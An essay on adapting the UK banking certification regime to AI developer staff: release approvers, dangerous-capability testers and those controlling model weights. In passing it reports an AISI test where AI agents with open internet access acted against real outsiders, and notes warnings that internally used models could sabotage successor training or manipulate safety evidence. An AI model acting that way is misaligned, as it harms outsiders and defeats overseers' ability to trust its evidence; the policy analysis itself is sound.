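# Fitness and propriety certification for technical staff in safety-critical AI roles

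## How British banks certify staff below senior management

The British Parliament requires banks and other financial firms to certify the fitness and propriety of employees in certain jobs below the top rank. At least once a year, a firm must check that each of these employees is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound enough for their particular job, and must record its conclusion in a written certificate. The employer issues the certificate without any official's signature, and it lasts at most 12 months.

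Certification is the middle tier of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), the rules that since 2016 have made individuals in British banks answerable for their conduct and fitness. The regime is run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave towards customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. About 139,000 people held certificates in June 2025, for roughly 262,000 functions, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025). Not all of them work in banks, since the regime now also covers insurers and most other firms under the FCA. On 22 October 2026 the two regulators proposed to end certification, as EconoTimes reported in *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000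 People* (2026), but it remains a legal duty for now.

Like banks, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) employ people well below the board whose mistakes or dishonesty could do great damage. Whether a yearly certificate from their employer would suit these people depends a good deal on what the certificate does in a bank and why Parliament chose it over the alternatives.

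### The three parts of the regime

Senior managers hold the top posts that the regulators have named, such as executive director or chief risk officer. A firm has needed a regulator's approval before it appoints one, and it must write a Statement of Responsibilities for each role so that it is clear who was responsible after a failure. HM Treasury reports that the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA 5,264 in the financial year 2024–25.

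Certified staff rank below senior managers but work in jobs where they could still do significant harm. The firm alone checks their fitness and propriety, before they start and then every year.

The Conduct Rules apply most widely, covering nearly everyone in a financial firm. They require staff to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and be open with the regulators. Senior managers must also follow further rules. At first the Conduct Rules covered only senior managers and certified staff. Banks had to apply them to the rest of their employees from 7 March 2017, according to Alleyne in *SMCR Reform in 2026*.

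The second and third parts differ in who must comply, though they are easy to confuse because a certified trader is subject to both. The trader must follow the Conduct Rules, and a regulator can take action against her if she breaks them. Her employer is responsible for certifying her, so if she trades for a year without a certificate, the bank has breached the certification duty.

### Why Parliament created a middle tier

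The regime grew out of the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the LIBOR scandal of 2012, when it emerged that bank staff had manipulated a benchmark interest rate. In July 2012 Parliament set up a commission of ten MPs and peers, chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, to examine the standards and culture of British banking. The commission reported in June 2013.

*Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, put much of the blame on the Approved Persons Regime, the existing system under which the regulator approved people before they took up certain posts. The Commission called it a "complex and confused mess". The regime worked mostly as a check before appointment, and nobody used it afterwards to make sure that people kept carrying out their responsibilities. It did not define those responsibilities well, so senior bankers could plead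 ignorance or say a committee was responsible when things went wrong. Its coverage was also "woefully narrow". Regulators could discipline only the people they had approved, which excluded many of those involved in the LIBOR scandal.

Certification began with this last complaint. The old regime was built around approving the holders of a limited set of posts, so it missed people below the top who could wreck a bank or cheat its customers. The Commission therefore proposed to split it in two. A Senior Persons Regime would regulate fewer people than before, but more strictly. A "Licensing Regime" would cover anyone in banking whose actions could seriously harm the bank, its reputation or its customers, except administrative staff and juniors with little autonomy.

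Because the lower tier would cover so many people, the Commission wanted it to run with as little bureaucracy as possible. It therefore dropped approval by the regulator and left employers to verify the fitness of their own staff. The two regulators together approved about 6,400 senior manager applications in 2024–25. If they had also needed to decide on every certified person every year, they would have faced more than twenty times as many decisions.

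A second reason was that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards did not want banks to pass the job of monitoring their staff to a regulator or professional body. A bank sees its employees daily and can retrain, move or dismiss them, and the Commission thought these tools more usable and proportionate in most cases than outside enforcement. It also recognised that banks might not be willing to use them. Its report cites the poor record of self-regulation in finance as the reason regulators should monitor how banks ran the scheme and take action against those that neglected it. The Commission also wanted one senior person in each bank to answer for how the bank performed the duty.

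Parliament dropped the word "licence" during the bill's passage and called the documents certificates, since banks would issue them. In the House of Lords, Labour's Lord Eatwell argued that a licence "surely refers to some level of professional competence", while the planned scheme offered only adherence to rules, Out-Law News reported. The Lords passed his amendment. When the bill returned to the Commons on 11 December 2013, the Treasury minister Sajid Javid asked MPs to reject it. Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate* (2013) records his argument that the word "licensing" would imply that a regulator had licensed the individuals, which was "precisely the opposite" of what the Commission had recommended.

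Tyrie also spoke against the amendment, though he sympathised with its aim. It would have made regulators approve everyone in the lower tier in advance, and he feared this would bring back the box-ticking of the old regime. He also objected to tying the scheme to the hope that banking might become a profession. The Commission thought that could take a generation, and that the checks on staff needed to start at once. Out-Law News reported that MPs voted the amendment down.

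The dispute was over substance as well as wording. A licence in Eatwell's sense would have shown the public that a banker had reached a professional standard. The certificate that Parliament settled on records only that an employer currently believes a person to be fit for a particular job.

### The duty in sections 63E and 63F

The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 added the scheme to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* as sections 63E and 63F. Section 63E sets out the firm's duty and the test for which jobs count, and section 63F covers the certificate. The senior manager rules took effect on 7 March 2016, and banks had until 7 March 2017 to identify everyone in the relevant jobs and issue their certificates.

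The process begins with the regulators, who decide which functions need a certificate. They may list a function only if it meets two conditions. It must not already be a "controlled function", one that requires the regulator's own approval, so the same function in a firm cannot fall into both tiers. And it must be a "significant-harm function". That test has two limbs:

- the job must give its holder a part in some side of the firm's regulated activities (the kinds of financial business for which a firm needs official permission);
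- that side of the business must carry a risk of "significant harm" to the firm itself or to a customer, or at least be work that "might involve" one.

Several features of this wording matter outside banking. The test concerns the job, not the character of whoever holds it. "Might involve" requires only a low likelihood of harm. The harm must also be "significant", which section 63E does not define or quantify. Under the statutory wording, only harm to the firm or its customers counts, so harm to strangers does not. The Commission had also wanted to count harm to a bank's reputation, but Parliament left that out as a separate heading. The statutory wording is the law, and it is narrower than an FCA press release of April 2026, which described certified staff as people whose roles could cause significant harm "to consumers or markets".

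The regulators must keep their lists under review, and must use their power to list jobs in the way they think will minimise the risk of unfit people doing them.

A firm must take reasonable care to ensure that no employee performs a listed function without a valid certificate from that firm. This duty is not absolute, so a bank that checked an applicant properly but was deceived by a good forgery has presumably met it. A bank fails to meet it if it has no system for identifying which staff need certificates. When a trader moves to another bank, the new employer must make its own assessment before certifying her.

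"Employee" here includes anyone who personally provides services to the firm under its supervision, direction or control, whoever pays their salary. A contractor or a person on secondment can therefore need a certificate. Under the guidance in *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, a bank may take into account what a contractor says about a secondee, but should consider how well the contractor knows the rules and how far its judgement can be trusted.

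Before issuing a certificate, the firm must be satisfied that the person is fit and proper to perform the function. It must consider in particular whether the person has the qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics that the regulators' rules require for that kind of work. The certificate must state that the firm is satisfied that the person is fit for the function. It must also describe the aspects of the firm's affairs in which the person will be involved, so a general statement that someone is a suitable employee is not enough.

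The FCA accepts an e-mail or a passage in a written staff appraisal as a certificate, provided that the firm applies the statutory standard where it differs from the appraisal's. One certificate may cover several functions and describe them broadly, but the firm still has to assess the person for everything the description covers.

A certificate is valid for 12 months from the day of issue, so one dated 1 March 2026 expires at the end of February 2027. A firm cannot set a longer period, but the FCA believes it may set a shorter one, because forcing a bank to vouch for someone for longer than it thinks wise would defeat the purpose. Unlike an approval under the old system, which stood unless somebody acted to remove it, a certificate lapses unless the employer decides again that the person is fit.

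If the firm decides against a certificate, it must tell the person in writing what steps, if any, it proposes to take as a result and why it proposes them. Read literally, this requires the firm to explain the steps, such as a transfer or a dismissal, and only by implication the finding of unfitness behind them. Neither section gives the employee an appeal to the regulator. FCA guidance is that a firm refusing a certificate should also consider whether the facts call for a report to the FCA that the person broke the Conduct Rules.

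The firm must keep a record of every employee who holds a valid certificate. Under separate rules, it reports these employees by function to the FCA for a directory.

No regulator judges the individual at any point in this sequence, because the firm's own judgement is enough for a certified function. The FCA's *FIT 1.2 Introduction* contrasts this with senior managers, for whom the firm must first satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper, and the FCA may then grant approval only if it is satisfied too. For certified functions, the regulators choose which functions are covered, write the standards of fitness and can act against a firm that runs the process badly. This arrangement relies on employers being willing to find their own valuable staff unfit, and on a regulator that knows the business well enough to notice when an employer is unwilling to do so.

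### The jobs on the FCA's list

The FCA listed eight certified functions in the April 2026 version of its rules. The PRA has its own list, and a job can be on both.

| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Client assets oversight | The person who oversees how the firm safeguards clients' money and property |
| Proprietary trader | Traders who deal for the firm itself, where this might cause significant harm |
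| Significant management | Heads of important business units, including internal ones such as IT or human resources |
| Functions requiring qualifications | Staff whose work requires a qualification under FCA rules, including trainees who do not have it yet |
| Managers of certified staff | Anyone who supervises a certified person, directly or indirectly, and is not a senior manager |
| Material risk taker | Staff whose work has a material effect on the firm's risks |
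| Client dealing | Staff who advise clients, arrange deals or manage investments |
| Algorithmic trading | Staff who approve trading algorithms or are responsible for their compliance |

Some entries on the list describe a task and others a rank, while the material risk taker function depends on how much a person's work can affect the firm's risks, whatever their title. Under the fifth entry, a bank that certifies a trader must also certify every manager between the trader and a senior manager. The functions often overlap, which is why there are far more certified functions than certified people. From 10 July 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, firms no longer have to certify the same person for overlapping functions.

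The FCA also excludes some work from certification. Purely administrative jobs do not count as client dealing, even when they involve talking to customers, because they involve no real discretion and do not require much technical skill. Someone covering for an unexpectedly absent colleague can usually work without a certificate for up to four weeks. In most functions, a properly supervised visitor from an overseas office can also do the work in Britain without a certificate for up to 30 days a year.

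### Three jobs at AI developers

Among the staff of a frontier developer, three kinds of job invite comparison with this tier.

The first belongs to the tester, who runs dangerous capability tests, which assess whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by building a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The tester designs the tasks, runs the model on them and reports the results, which other people in the company rely on. If the tester is careless, or slants the results to please a colleague with a launch date, the company may release a model in the false belief that it is safe.

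An engineer with weight access can reach a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's controls. The engineer may need this access for ordinary reasons, such as keeping the training computers running or preparing a model for customers. The job differs from others in how much one person could give away, by theft or by letting an intruder in.

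A release approver is a person whose agreement a company requires before it puts a model into use, whether publicly or internally, such as on the company's own software. Some release approvers are chief executives or board members, who would be senior managers in a bank. The comparison with certified staff applies to those below that level, such as the head of a safety team who must sign off on a launch.

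Technical staff in safety-critical AI roles do not need a certificate under sections 63E and 63F for this work. The duty to certify applies only to firms with permission to do financial business, and only in relation to that business, which does not include training AI models. The banking rules can therefore be applied to AI staff only by analogy, and the significant-harm test does not fit them well. Parliament designed that test to protect a bank and its customers, for example from a rogue trader. A tester who overlooks a model's ability to design weapons mainly endangers people who have never dealt with the AI company, and a law that copied the banking test word for word would leave them out.

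## Which AI jobs would need a certificate

The FCA's list of certified functions already includes algorithmic trading, which covers people who decide whether automated trading software may go into use. Their work is the closest in British banking to that of a tester or release approver at an AI developer.

### The algorithmic trading function

A person performs this function if they approve the deployment of a trading algorithm, a change to one, or a combination of several. They also perform it if they decide whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, or have significant responsibility for managing the checks on whether it still complies. These obligations include the regulators' requirements and the rules of the exchanges and other venues where the firm trades.

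The FCA counts testing, such as validation and stress testing, as part of this work, so someone who decides from test results that an algorithm complies needs a certificate. The programmer who wrote the algorithm does not need one. On the most natural reading, a junior colleague who runs the tests and reports the results does not need one either.

It makes no difference whether the firm wrote the algorithm or bought it. If a firm already uses an algorithm on one exchange and takes it to another where it has never traded, that counts as a deployment too.

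Approvals often carry several signatures. If a risk officer signs for an algorithm's trading limits and a compliance officer signs for its legality, both need certificates because they have approved different aspects of it. If a manager and her director both sign for the trading limits, only the director counts as the approver, provided the firm's procedures require the director to review the manager's decision in detail. Otherwise, both count. A firm therefore cannot exempt the person who did the real checking by adding a more senior signature.

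The FCA considers an algorithm "deployed" once it can generate or accept orders, even if it has not yet traded or is waiting for certain market conditions. An algorithm that cannot trade because it is still in development is not deployed, so nobody needs a certificate to approve work on it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets separate rules for how trading firms test and release algorithms. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. A firm's senior management must designate a person to authorise each deployment or substantial update. The firm must record who made each material change to its trading software, who approved it and when. It must test algorithms in an environment separate from the one where it trades and, before deployment, set limits on the price, value and number of orders.

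The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a competent team that took no part in developing the code to test it. *Testing and deployment*, a chapter of its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, treats a variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version, as a new algorithm that needs its own tests and approval.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had documented procedures that made clear who was accountable for developing, testing and deploying an algorithm, and many deployments needed approval from a wide range of business areas. Some firms had no formal procedure, and at those firms it was often unclear who was responsible for key steps. Some lists of algorithms did not name the people allowed to operate them. At some firms the compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge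 what the algorithms did. The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it also used attestations (formal assurances that a firm will meet a requirement) with two of them.

This FCA review looked at procedures and did not compare certified approvers with uncertified ones, so it does not show whether certificates improved any decision. The weakness among compliance staff still carries over to AI, because a release approver who cannot understand a test report adds little beyond a signature.

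### A faulty deployment at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in releasing software. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later reconstructed what had happened.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had to add code to its order router to prepare for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The router splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market. The new code was to replace an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the switch that had once turned that function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to the old function when an order was complete, and it did not retest the function afterwards.

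Knight began putting the new code on its eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

Before trading began on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, orders for the new programme set off the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there as well. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying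 the findings.

Under the British function, whoever approved this deployment would have needed a certificate. The technician who missed the server approved nothing, so probably would not have needed one.

It is also doubtful that a fitness check would have prevented the loss. The SEC blamed Knight's controls, and its findings do not depend on anyone being dishonest or unqualified. It thought a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, argues against this kind of reasoning because pointing to what people should have done does not explain what they did, which made sense to them given their goals and what they could see. This is a fair objection to treating the lack of a double-check as the whole explanation, but it gives no more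 support to the claim that a better-vetted approver would have noticed the server.

Knight did have a yearly certificate for its controls, but not for its people. American rules required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. In March 2012 he instead signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing the drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed similar wording in a report to him, and all of them believed that Knight was compliant. But the reviews they relied on had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

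### Release approvers

The algorithmic trading function is a good precedent for certifying release approvers. Each approver decides whether to release a particular piece of software, and the company can look up who approved what. A developer that publicly releases a model without noticing that it has a dangerous ability has made roughly the mistake that the trading function is meant to prevent.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described this job in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff reported the test results and made recommendations on deployment. The chief executive and the officer then decided whether the model was safely below a dangerous level of ability, and settled any questions about its release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by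 the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic had promised to appoint such an officer since the first version of the policy.

However, company policies are a poor basis for a legal definition because they can change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A rule that covered "the Responsible Scaling Officer" would depend on the company keeping that title and giving its holder the same powers. The FCA's approach of naming the decision, whatever the job title, would be more durable.

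Copying the FCA's rule on seniority would create another problem. Suppose a chief executive and a head of safety must both approve a release on the same grounds, and the chief executive must review it in detail. Under the rule, only the chief executive counts as giving the approval. But in a bank, the chief executive is a senior manager and needs no certificate for that work, so nobody would hold a certificate for approving the release. The head of safety might still need one for managing certified testers, but she would then be assessed on her management rather than her judgement of models.

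Trading firms can have the same gap, because the FCA found that at some of them a senior manager approves every change to an algorithm. The gap would matter more at an AI developer, which releases few major models and has good reason to involve its chief executive in each release. A definition for AI should cover everyone below senior manager whose agreement the company requires to release a model, regardless of who else must approve it.

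### Testers

A tester fits the certification model when a decision depends on their findings. In a dangerous capability test, somebody has to judge at many points whether the evidence is good enough, and a company may release an AI model based on that judgement.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test without them can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating a model's ability to be low. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than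 we would like".

The more a conclusion rests on judgement, the stronger the case for checking the competence and honesty of the person who reaches it. This applies to the lead tester who decides that a model falls below a threshold. The case is much weaker for an engineer who writes the software that runs the tests, or for a biologist who marks test answers but has no say in what the marks mean.

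The PRA's expectation that testers should not have built the code is harder to apply to AI. The people who trained a model may know best how to draw out its abilities, so excluding them could make the tests worse. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result. A sensible compromise would let them help with the tests but have someone else decide what the results show.

Testers also make a kind of decision that the trading rules barely cover. A trading firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, so a bad test usually leads only to a wrong answer, whereas a dangerous capability test can do damage while it is running.

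In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a routine evaluation of the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that work through many-step tasks on their own. To measure the agents' full ability, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, both common practice. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of resulting harm.

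AISI acknowledged that its own choices had helped make this possible. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access in each case. AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening security and changing how it makes decisions about risk.

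Deciding what a model can reach during a test is therefore comparable to deciding on a release. At a developer, that decision belongs in the tester's function even though no finding depends on it. A certificate would be a modest safeguard, because AISI's difficulty was an old judgement that nobody had reopened in time, which can happen to competent people. In a follow-up later in October, AISI (2026) also investigated how the models' failure to act as intended had contributed to the incident, and no check on staff would have prevented that failure.

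### Engineers with weight access

The algorithmic trading function is a poor template for certifying engineers who have access to model weights. It covers people because of the decisions they make, whereas these engineers pose a risk because of their access and may make no decisions that matter to safety.

The FCA's material risk taker function provides a reasonable argument for including engineers who can access the weights, since they surely affect the firm's risks, but this does less to show that certifying them would help. A bank certifying a trader can examine a year of her trading decisions, whereas an engineer's year of access normally leaves a record of routine maintenance, which would look much the same if she were planning a theft.

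The group is also hard to define. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to end standing access to its weights. An engineer who needs access would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and would then receive only the permissions needed, for a limited time. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Under such a system, hardly anyone would have access as a permanent part of the job, the way a trader has a trading desk, but many people could obtain it for an afternoon.

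But the colleague who approves the request and anyone who can change the controls do make decisions. Both resemble the person who approves an algorithm's deployment, so the function could cover them and leave out the engineers who use the access.

For everyone else, vetting and technical barriers seem better suited to the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a recommendation for the whole industry. By the time AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to need internal controls or monitoring that restrict every employee and contractor, including the chief executive. Such controls are meant to work even against someone the company has wrongly found fit.

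### Harm to outsiders

The "significant harm" test, which covers only harm to the firm and its customers, is too narrow even for trading algorithms. During the 45 minutes of Knight's error, the prices of 37 shares moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for more than half the trading in them. Some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

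Other financial rules already cover wider harm. The American rule that Knight broke requires brokers to control their risks so that they do not endanger other market participants or the stability of the financial system. Under RTS 6, a firm's testing must ensure that an algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading. A definition for AI jobs could likewise cover severe harm to anyone.

### Models in use before release

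A definition of certified jobs tied to public release would come too late, because developers use new models on their own work before release, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. Anthropic describes in its 2026 policy the danger that a model widely used inside an AI company could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating the training of successor models or the evidence about their safety. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also places risks earlier than before, during development.

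The FCA's definition of "deployed" is helpful here because it depends on what an algorithm can do, not on whether anyone is using it yet. Its exception for algorithms still in development would be dangerous at an AI company, which could claim the exception for every unreleased model. A better definition would count a model as deployed once it can act on anything outside the isolated environment where the company trains and tests it. Under that definition, a certified person would have to approve letting a model edit the company's own software, perhaps months before a public launch.

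Developers change models often, so the definition must also specify which changes count. If every variation needed its own approval, as the PRA expects for algorithms, approvers might have to sign several times a day and read very little of what they approve. RTS 6 requires authorisation only for a "substantial update". Most of the trading firms in the FCA's review had a clear definition of a material change, and some also checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. For an AI model, removing a filter or adding internet access can matter more than further training. Releasing an existing model to a new group of users with weaker safeguards resembles taking an algorithm to a new exchange, and should count for the same reason.

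### Committee members

The FCA's example of a manager who needs a certificate includes a committee member who has authority, together with others, to commit the firm. The same rule should apply to members of a release committee at an AI developer. If five people vote by majority, the company does not strictly need any one member's agreement, so a definition that covered only "required" approvals might miss all five. The definition should therefore mention votes explicitly. Someone who advises the committee without voting would not need a certificate, unless their test finding means they count as a tester.

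Non-executive directors do not need certificates for their work in that role. If an AI certification scheme kept this exclusion, a board safety committee made up of outside directors would be exempt even if it could stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, is a similar body. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's published risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval. The trustees are not employees under anyone's direction, so an employer's certificate would hardly make sense for them.

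### Contractors and outside evaluators

A contractor who works under the developer's direction would need a certificate on the same terms as an employee, because the British definition of "employee" is based on supervision and control. The developer should not control how an independent evaluator such as AISI tests a model, since the value of the result depends on that independence. A scheme that applied only to developers would therefore not have covered the people who approved the conditions of AISI's July test.

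Requiring developers to certify outside evaluators would be worse than leaving those evaluators uncertified, because a company could refuse a certificate to an evaluator whose findings it disliked. If the law covered evaluation organisations, they could certify their own staff instead.

A simpler rule could apply on the developer's side, where a certified tester would decide whether an outside result is sound enough to rely on. RTS 6 similarly lets a trading firm test in a vendor's environment but leaves the firm fully responsible for the testing. The certified tester would need access to the methods as well as the conclusion. In the FCA's review, firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the algorithm.

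### Staff abroad

Many of the most important people would fall outside the scheme because they work outside Britain. Several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have their headquarters in the United States. Under the FCA's rules, an overseas firm needs certificates only for functions that staff perform from a British office. The person in California who approves a release would therefore not need a certificate, even though a tester in London would.

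British firms face a wider rule. Their staff abroad need certificates if they deal with clients in Britain, and their material risk takers need them wherever they work. An AI scheme could adopt the rule on material risk takers for British developers, but it would not cover American ones.

A practice at trading firms might partly solve this problem. Many of the firms in the FCA's review created and deployed algorithms globally but still put them through British controls and approval. An AI developer could similarly appoint a certified person in London whose agreement it needs before it offers a model in Britain. But that person would have no say over a model in use inside the Californian headquarters, or over the weights stored there.

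### Work done by AI agents

AI agents cannot hold certificates, because the law covers employees who personally provide services, and it makes little sense to ask whether software is honest or financially sound. Yet agents may do a growing share of the work in these three jobs. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage at which AI systems carry out much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and warns that much of the key evidence might then be suspect because the systems could have manipulated it.

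If an agent runs the tests and writes the report, the person who accepts the report should count as having made the finding. Accepting it could easily become a formality. When a director signs a manager's decision without reviewing it, the FCA treats both as decision-makers, so the person who did the checking still needs a certificate. When an agent did the checking, the person who accepted the report is the only one left to certify. The scheme would have to require that person to review the work in enough detail to be able to reject it, and give them the time to do so.

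The FCA's exclusion for simple client-dealing jobs would be a poor fit for AI jobs, because the FCA considers it likely to cover roles that are largely automated. In a bank, the exclusion spares clerks from pointless assessments. In AI testing, it could exempt a company from certifying its last human approver if that person's job had been reduced to pressing a button.

AI agents can also have the kind of access that people worry about engineers having. Anthropic plans to monitor its AI development for concerning behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems. A rule on who may grant access to model weights should therefore apply equally when the recipient is an agent.

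### A draft definition and a headcount

The three functions could read as follows.

| Function | A person performs it by | It leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Giving an agreement or casting a vote that the developer requires before a model can first act outside its isolated training and test environment, before a substantial change to the model, its safeguards or its tools, or before an offer to a new group of users | Engineers who prepare the release; advisers without a vote |
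| Dangerous capability testing | Deciding for the developer whether a model could help cause severe harm to anyone, whether the tests were good enough to tell, or what a model may reach during a test | Staff who build tasks, run them or report results without deciding what they mean |
| Weight access control | Deciding which people or AI systems may reach the weights, or approving a change to the controls on them | Engineers who only use access that someone else granted |

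Senior managers would not need a certificate, as in banking, but contractors working under the developer's direction would. Anyone who accepts an AI agent's work on one of these decisions would count as performing the function themselves. The draft also keeps the banking rule that anyone who manages a certified person needs a certificate, unless they are a senior manager.

This example uses a hypothetical developer with 2,000 staff, including contractors, to illustrate how many people might need a certificate. For simplicity, nobody belongs to more than one group.

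| Group | People | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in decisions on release | 12 | 9 |
| Work on dangerous capability tests | 60 | 14 |
| Can grant or obtain access to the weights | 150 | 10 |
| Manage certified staff | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 229 | 40 |

Three of the twelve people who decide on releases would count as senior managers in a bank, so they need no certificate. Testers need one only if they settle findings or test conditions. That leaves 40 people to certify, or 2 per cent of the workforce, few enough for someone who knows the work to assess each of them properly. Certifying everyone who can obtain the weights would add 140 people and bring the total to 180. Most of the company's assessment effort would then go to engineers who make very few decisions that an assessor could examine.

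## What fitness and propriety would mean for AI staff

The employer in this example would have to decide whether each of the 40 people is fit and proper. British firms take their guidance on this test from FIT, a part of the FCA's rulebook. *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists three considerations as the most important: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness.

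### The three criteria

A firm judges honesty, integrity and reputation mainly by a person's record. The FCA's *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation* lists sixteen matters to consider, including criminal convictions, adverse findings in civil cases, disciplinary proceedings and dismissals. A finding of bullying counts even if it came from an employer's internal process. The firm should also consider whether the person has been candid with regulators and is willing to follow their rules. A person's reputation matters if, given their responsibilities, it might harm the firm.

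Competence and capability concern the particular job. Under the FCA's *FIT 2.2 Competence and capability*, a firm should ask whether the person meets any applicable training requirements, has shown through experience and training that they are suitable, and has enough time to do the work. The firm should also consider any finding that the person was negligent or lacked skill.

Financial soundness covers less than the term suggests. The FCA's *FIT 2.3 Financial soundness* mentions court-ordered debts that a person has not paid within a reasonable time, and bankruptcy or similar arrangements with creditors. The FCA does not normally ask for a statement of someone's assets. It does not treat having little money as a bar in itself, and it expects firms to take a similar view.

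These lists are open-ended guidance, so a firm has to weigh how relevant and important each matter is. It should assess the job the person is actually doing at the time, using an up-to-date job description.

Someone can meet one criterion and fail another. When an adviser moves from mortgages to investments, the FCA accepts that the firm may not need to reassess her integrity, reputation or finances, and can concentrate on what she knows about investments. Similarly, a tester who moves from testing AI models for cyberattack risks to testing them for biological weapons risks would be as honest as before, but might not know enough about viruses. Training could teach her about viruses, but it would not stop a brilliant tester from hiding bad results.

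### Misconduct outside work

New FCA guidance on how far a firm should consider an employee's private life took effect on 1 September 2026. Dishonesty or a lack of integrity outside work is always relevant. Violence or sexual misconduct may be relevant if there is a "material risk" that the person will behave similarly at work. In *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* (2025), the FCA defines a material risk as one that is not remote or speculative, and warns firms not to assume that people will repeat their private conduct at work.

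Some conduct can count even if it is unlikely to be repeated. It may show a willingness to disregard ethical or legal obligations, abuse a position of trust or exploit vulnerable people, or be serious enough to undermine public confidence in the regulatory system. Seven respondents to the FCA's consultation objected that firms would have to judge their employees' personal ethics. The FCA replied that a firm would rely on objective evidence of repeated misconduct, but dropped an example about frequent minor driving offences, which respondents had found too strict and hard to apply.

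Firms do not have to monitor employees' private lives or social media accounts, and they can ignore trivial or implausible allegations. Employees may lawfully express controversial views, even if those views upset colleagues, unless their posts point to a material risk of misconduct such as harassment at work. The FCA estimated that its fitness guidance would cost an average firm £800 to introduce and £400 a year after that.

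Most of this would work as well for AI staff. If an engineer had broken into a stranger's computer at the weekend, her employer would have good reason not to let her control access to model weights. An old dismissal for drinking would matter only if drinking still affected her ability to do the job.

Public confidence is harder to apply as a criterion for AI staff. Maintaining confidence in the financial system is one of the FCA's statutory objectives, but even the FCA accepts that firms may reasonably not apply this as a separate test. An AI scheme would have no such objective unless a law created one. A company that defined public confidence for itself might confuse it with its own image, which could harm staff who criticise it publicly.

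### Honesty and money in the three jobs

A tester can mislead people without reporting a false number. She can repeat a test until the result is reassuring, leave out the attempts in which the model succeeded, or describe a narrow test as a broad one. Her honesty therefore depends on whether she reports how she got a result, including the choices she made after seeing the first figures.

An honest release approver gives the real reasons for a decision and admits when she has not read the evidence. An honest engineer uses her access to model weights only for the purpose she stated. If she loses a laptop or gives someone too much access by mistake, she reports it before anyone else finds out.

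Financial soundness, as the FCA describes it, probably matters most for engineers, because someone in serious debt may be easier to bribe. But FIT mentions only debts that have reached a court or led to an arrangement with creditors, so an engineer who secretly owes a friend a large sum would pass. Background checks for insider risk go further.

### What makes a tester competent

Much of a tester's skill lies in elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

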